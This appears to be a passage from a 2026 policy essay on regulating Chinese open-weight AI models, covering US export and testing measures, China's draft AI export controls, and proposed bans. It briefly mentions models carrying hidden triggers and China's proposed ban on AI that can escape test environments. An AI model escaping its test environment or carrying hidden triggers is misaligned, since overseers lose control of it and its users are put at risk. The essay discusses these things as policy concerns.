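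Anthropic would also gain from a ban, as Amodei acknowledges. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. Amodei's rejection of a ban counts against the accusation, though chip controls and action against distillation would hurt many of the competitors that a ban would. OpenAI and Google rely on the same closed business model as Anthropic, so commercial interest alone does not explain who signed.

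### What Washington has done since

The administration did not impose a ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October it had not responded to distillation by putting any of the developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Zhou instead describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published advice for American companies on defending against distillation (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

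The White House also worked on testing models before release. On 2 June it issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By late July it had nearly finished a framework under which companies would submit their most advanced models for review. Forlini described the framework as technically voluntary and thought it unclear how the administration would enforce it. American companies have good reason to take part after what happened to Fable 5, but Moonshot AI and Z.ai have much less reason to submit a model before publishing it.

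Congress has considered binding rules in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would cover developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check it every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. In July, the draft's two sponsors introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

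The draft's test is based on a model's ability and its developer's revenue, so a large company could not avoid it through its choice of open-weight or API-only release. But revenue is a poor measure of danger for open weights. A start-up that earns $100 million a year could publish the weights of a very capable model without an audit, and once others host copies, the harm the model can do no longer depends on the start-up's size.

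Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the sponsor of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, says it would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as leaks of personal data, censorship and help with biological or chemical weapons, then publish its findings. Only models that American persons develop and make available count as "qualified open models". On 1 September a House subcommittee approved the bill and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

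The Act would not stop anyone from using a Chinese model. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the Act of double standards for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The criticism has some merit, because a model's origin is a poor guide to how well it refuses harmful requests once someone has altered it. Origin is more relevant to censorship and hidden triggers, so a company may reasonably want to know who trained the model.

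Others want the government to increase the supply of American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security without risking antitrust cases if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule addresses the complaint that American releases are too irregular to plan around, but it would pressure evaluators to approve a model as its release date approached.

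In the strongest measure so far, the Commerce Department on 16 November restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres must also identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries with a high risk of smuggling need additional licences.

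This rule is close to Amodei's first request. It also fits the argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The rule can slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does little to limit the use of models already released. K3, for example, can run on sixteen H200 chips, which is far below the limit.

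### China's draft export rules

China's government has encouraged open-weight models, and Chinese companies have used them to win customers abroad. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, in recent years mostly methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries.

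The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists among the bans AI that is very good at writing malicious code or escaping from test environments, and models trained on China's most sensitive data. A frontier model, including its weights and source code, would need a licence if it met any one of these criteria:

- it has at least two trillion weights;
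- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard for measures such as intelligence or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower draft, in which the size and rank criteria apply only to models trained on "important data". On either reading, the number of weights is a crude test of danger. GLM-5.3 has far fewer weights than K3, which has 2.8 trillion, but was much better at turning flaws into attacks.

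How difficult a model would be to export depends on how it is released. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Ministry of Commerce's explanation of the proposal to add AI and other technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Suppose a Chinese developer finished a new model with three trillion weights that was subject to the licence rules but not banned from export.

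| What the developer does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API or app | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights | An automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue more or less on filing |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign cloud company to run | An ordinary licence |

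Sending the weights to one American cloud company would be harder than publishing them for anyone to download. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development, and a private transfer gives China less of the influence that comes with a widely used model.

A banned technology could not get a licence, so this part of the draft could prevent an open release because of what the model can do, which neither American law nor the EU's automatic rules do. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general model that is very good at writing exploits. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), considers the scope of the controls unsettled.

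The rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. The ministry has partly closed this gap by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies until then. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, within a week of the announcement.

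The interim system has not stopped open release, but two successes reported by state media are weak evidence of how officials will treat a more dangerous model. Colville asks whether the automatic licences will be a formality or a new means of control, which may depend on whether officials can refuse one. The public could comment on the changes until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

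Companies have meanwhile become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft may have influenced both decisions. However, Alibaba had also kept earlier top models, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, behind an API, so it may instead have withheld the weights to sell access.

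### A ban on business use

A ban on business use would force a hospital in Ohio to stop using GLM-5.2, even on its own servers, while a criminal group with the same file could keep using it. Amodei raises this objection, noting that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who say hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Those hackers were already breaking the law, so they would be unlikely to obey a ban.

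A ban might still reduce misuse somewhat if it also stopped American companies from hosting Chinese models. People who cannot run GLM-5.2 themselves would have fewer places to rent it, and some unskilled attackers might give up. Others would find a host abroad, perhaps one less willing to cooperate with American police. The ban would also reduce what Chinese developers earn from American customers, though Moonshot AI and Z.ai could still sell elsewhere.

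The burden would fall on honest users. According to figures Global Times cites from Vercel, a company that routes requests between models, open-weight models handled 54% of tokens on 25 August, mainly because of several Chinese models. One company's traffic on one day is weak evidence about the whole economy, but many firms would clearly have to pay more or use weaker models. Defenders such as Hugging Face would also lose a useful tool.

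The better reason to restrict Chinese models is that they might contain hidden triggers or write insecure code. That would endanger the businesses that use them, and a ban would apply to those businesses. A narrower rule for power grids, defence suppliers and government agencies would cover the worst cases with much less disruption.

### Mandatory testing and foreign developers

Testing is a better fit for the danger because it measures what a model can do, regardless of where it comes from. It can also be done before publication, while a government can still prevent the release. Tests of open-weight models would have to cover altered versions too. A rule that selects models for testing by training computation alone could miss a distilled model, which may be nearly as capable as its teacher after far less training.

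The larger difficulty is jurisdiction. If Congress made such tests compulsory, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to comply, but they already withhold the weights of their strongest models. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from China, and Moonshot AI could publish its next one in Beijing without submitting it to CAISI for testing. American officials could then test the model only after its release, when anyone could download it.

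The United States could forbid American companies to host untested models. Moonshot AI's licence shows that it wants income from large hosts, so the risk of losing American ones would give it a reason to submit a model for testing early. The threat would work less well on a developer that earns little in the United States, and it would not work on one that wants to spread its model as widely as possible.

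Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, but he thinks limited cooperation is possible because neither the US nor China wants terrorists to have biological weapons. China's draft export rules give him some support. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that AI for writing malicious code could threaten all of humanity if "non-state actors" got hold of it, a warning American officials could also have given.

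The two governments could each test their own developers' models by an agreed method, without showing each other the models. They could share the results, or at least confirm that a model had passed before its weights went online. Each would have to trust the other's testers, and Amodei's other demands make that harder. China's foreign ministry said the November chip rule broke understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response. The chip controls may slow the development of dangerous Chinese models, but they also antagonise China's government, whose help a global testing system would need.
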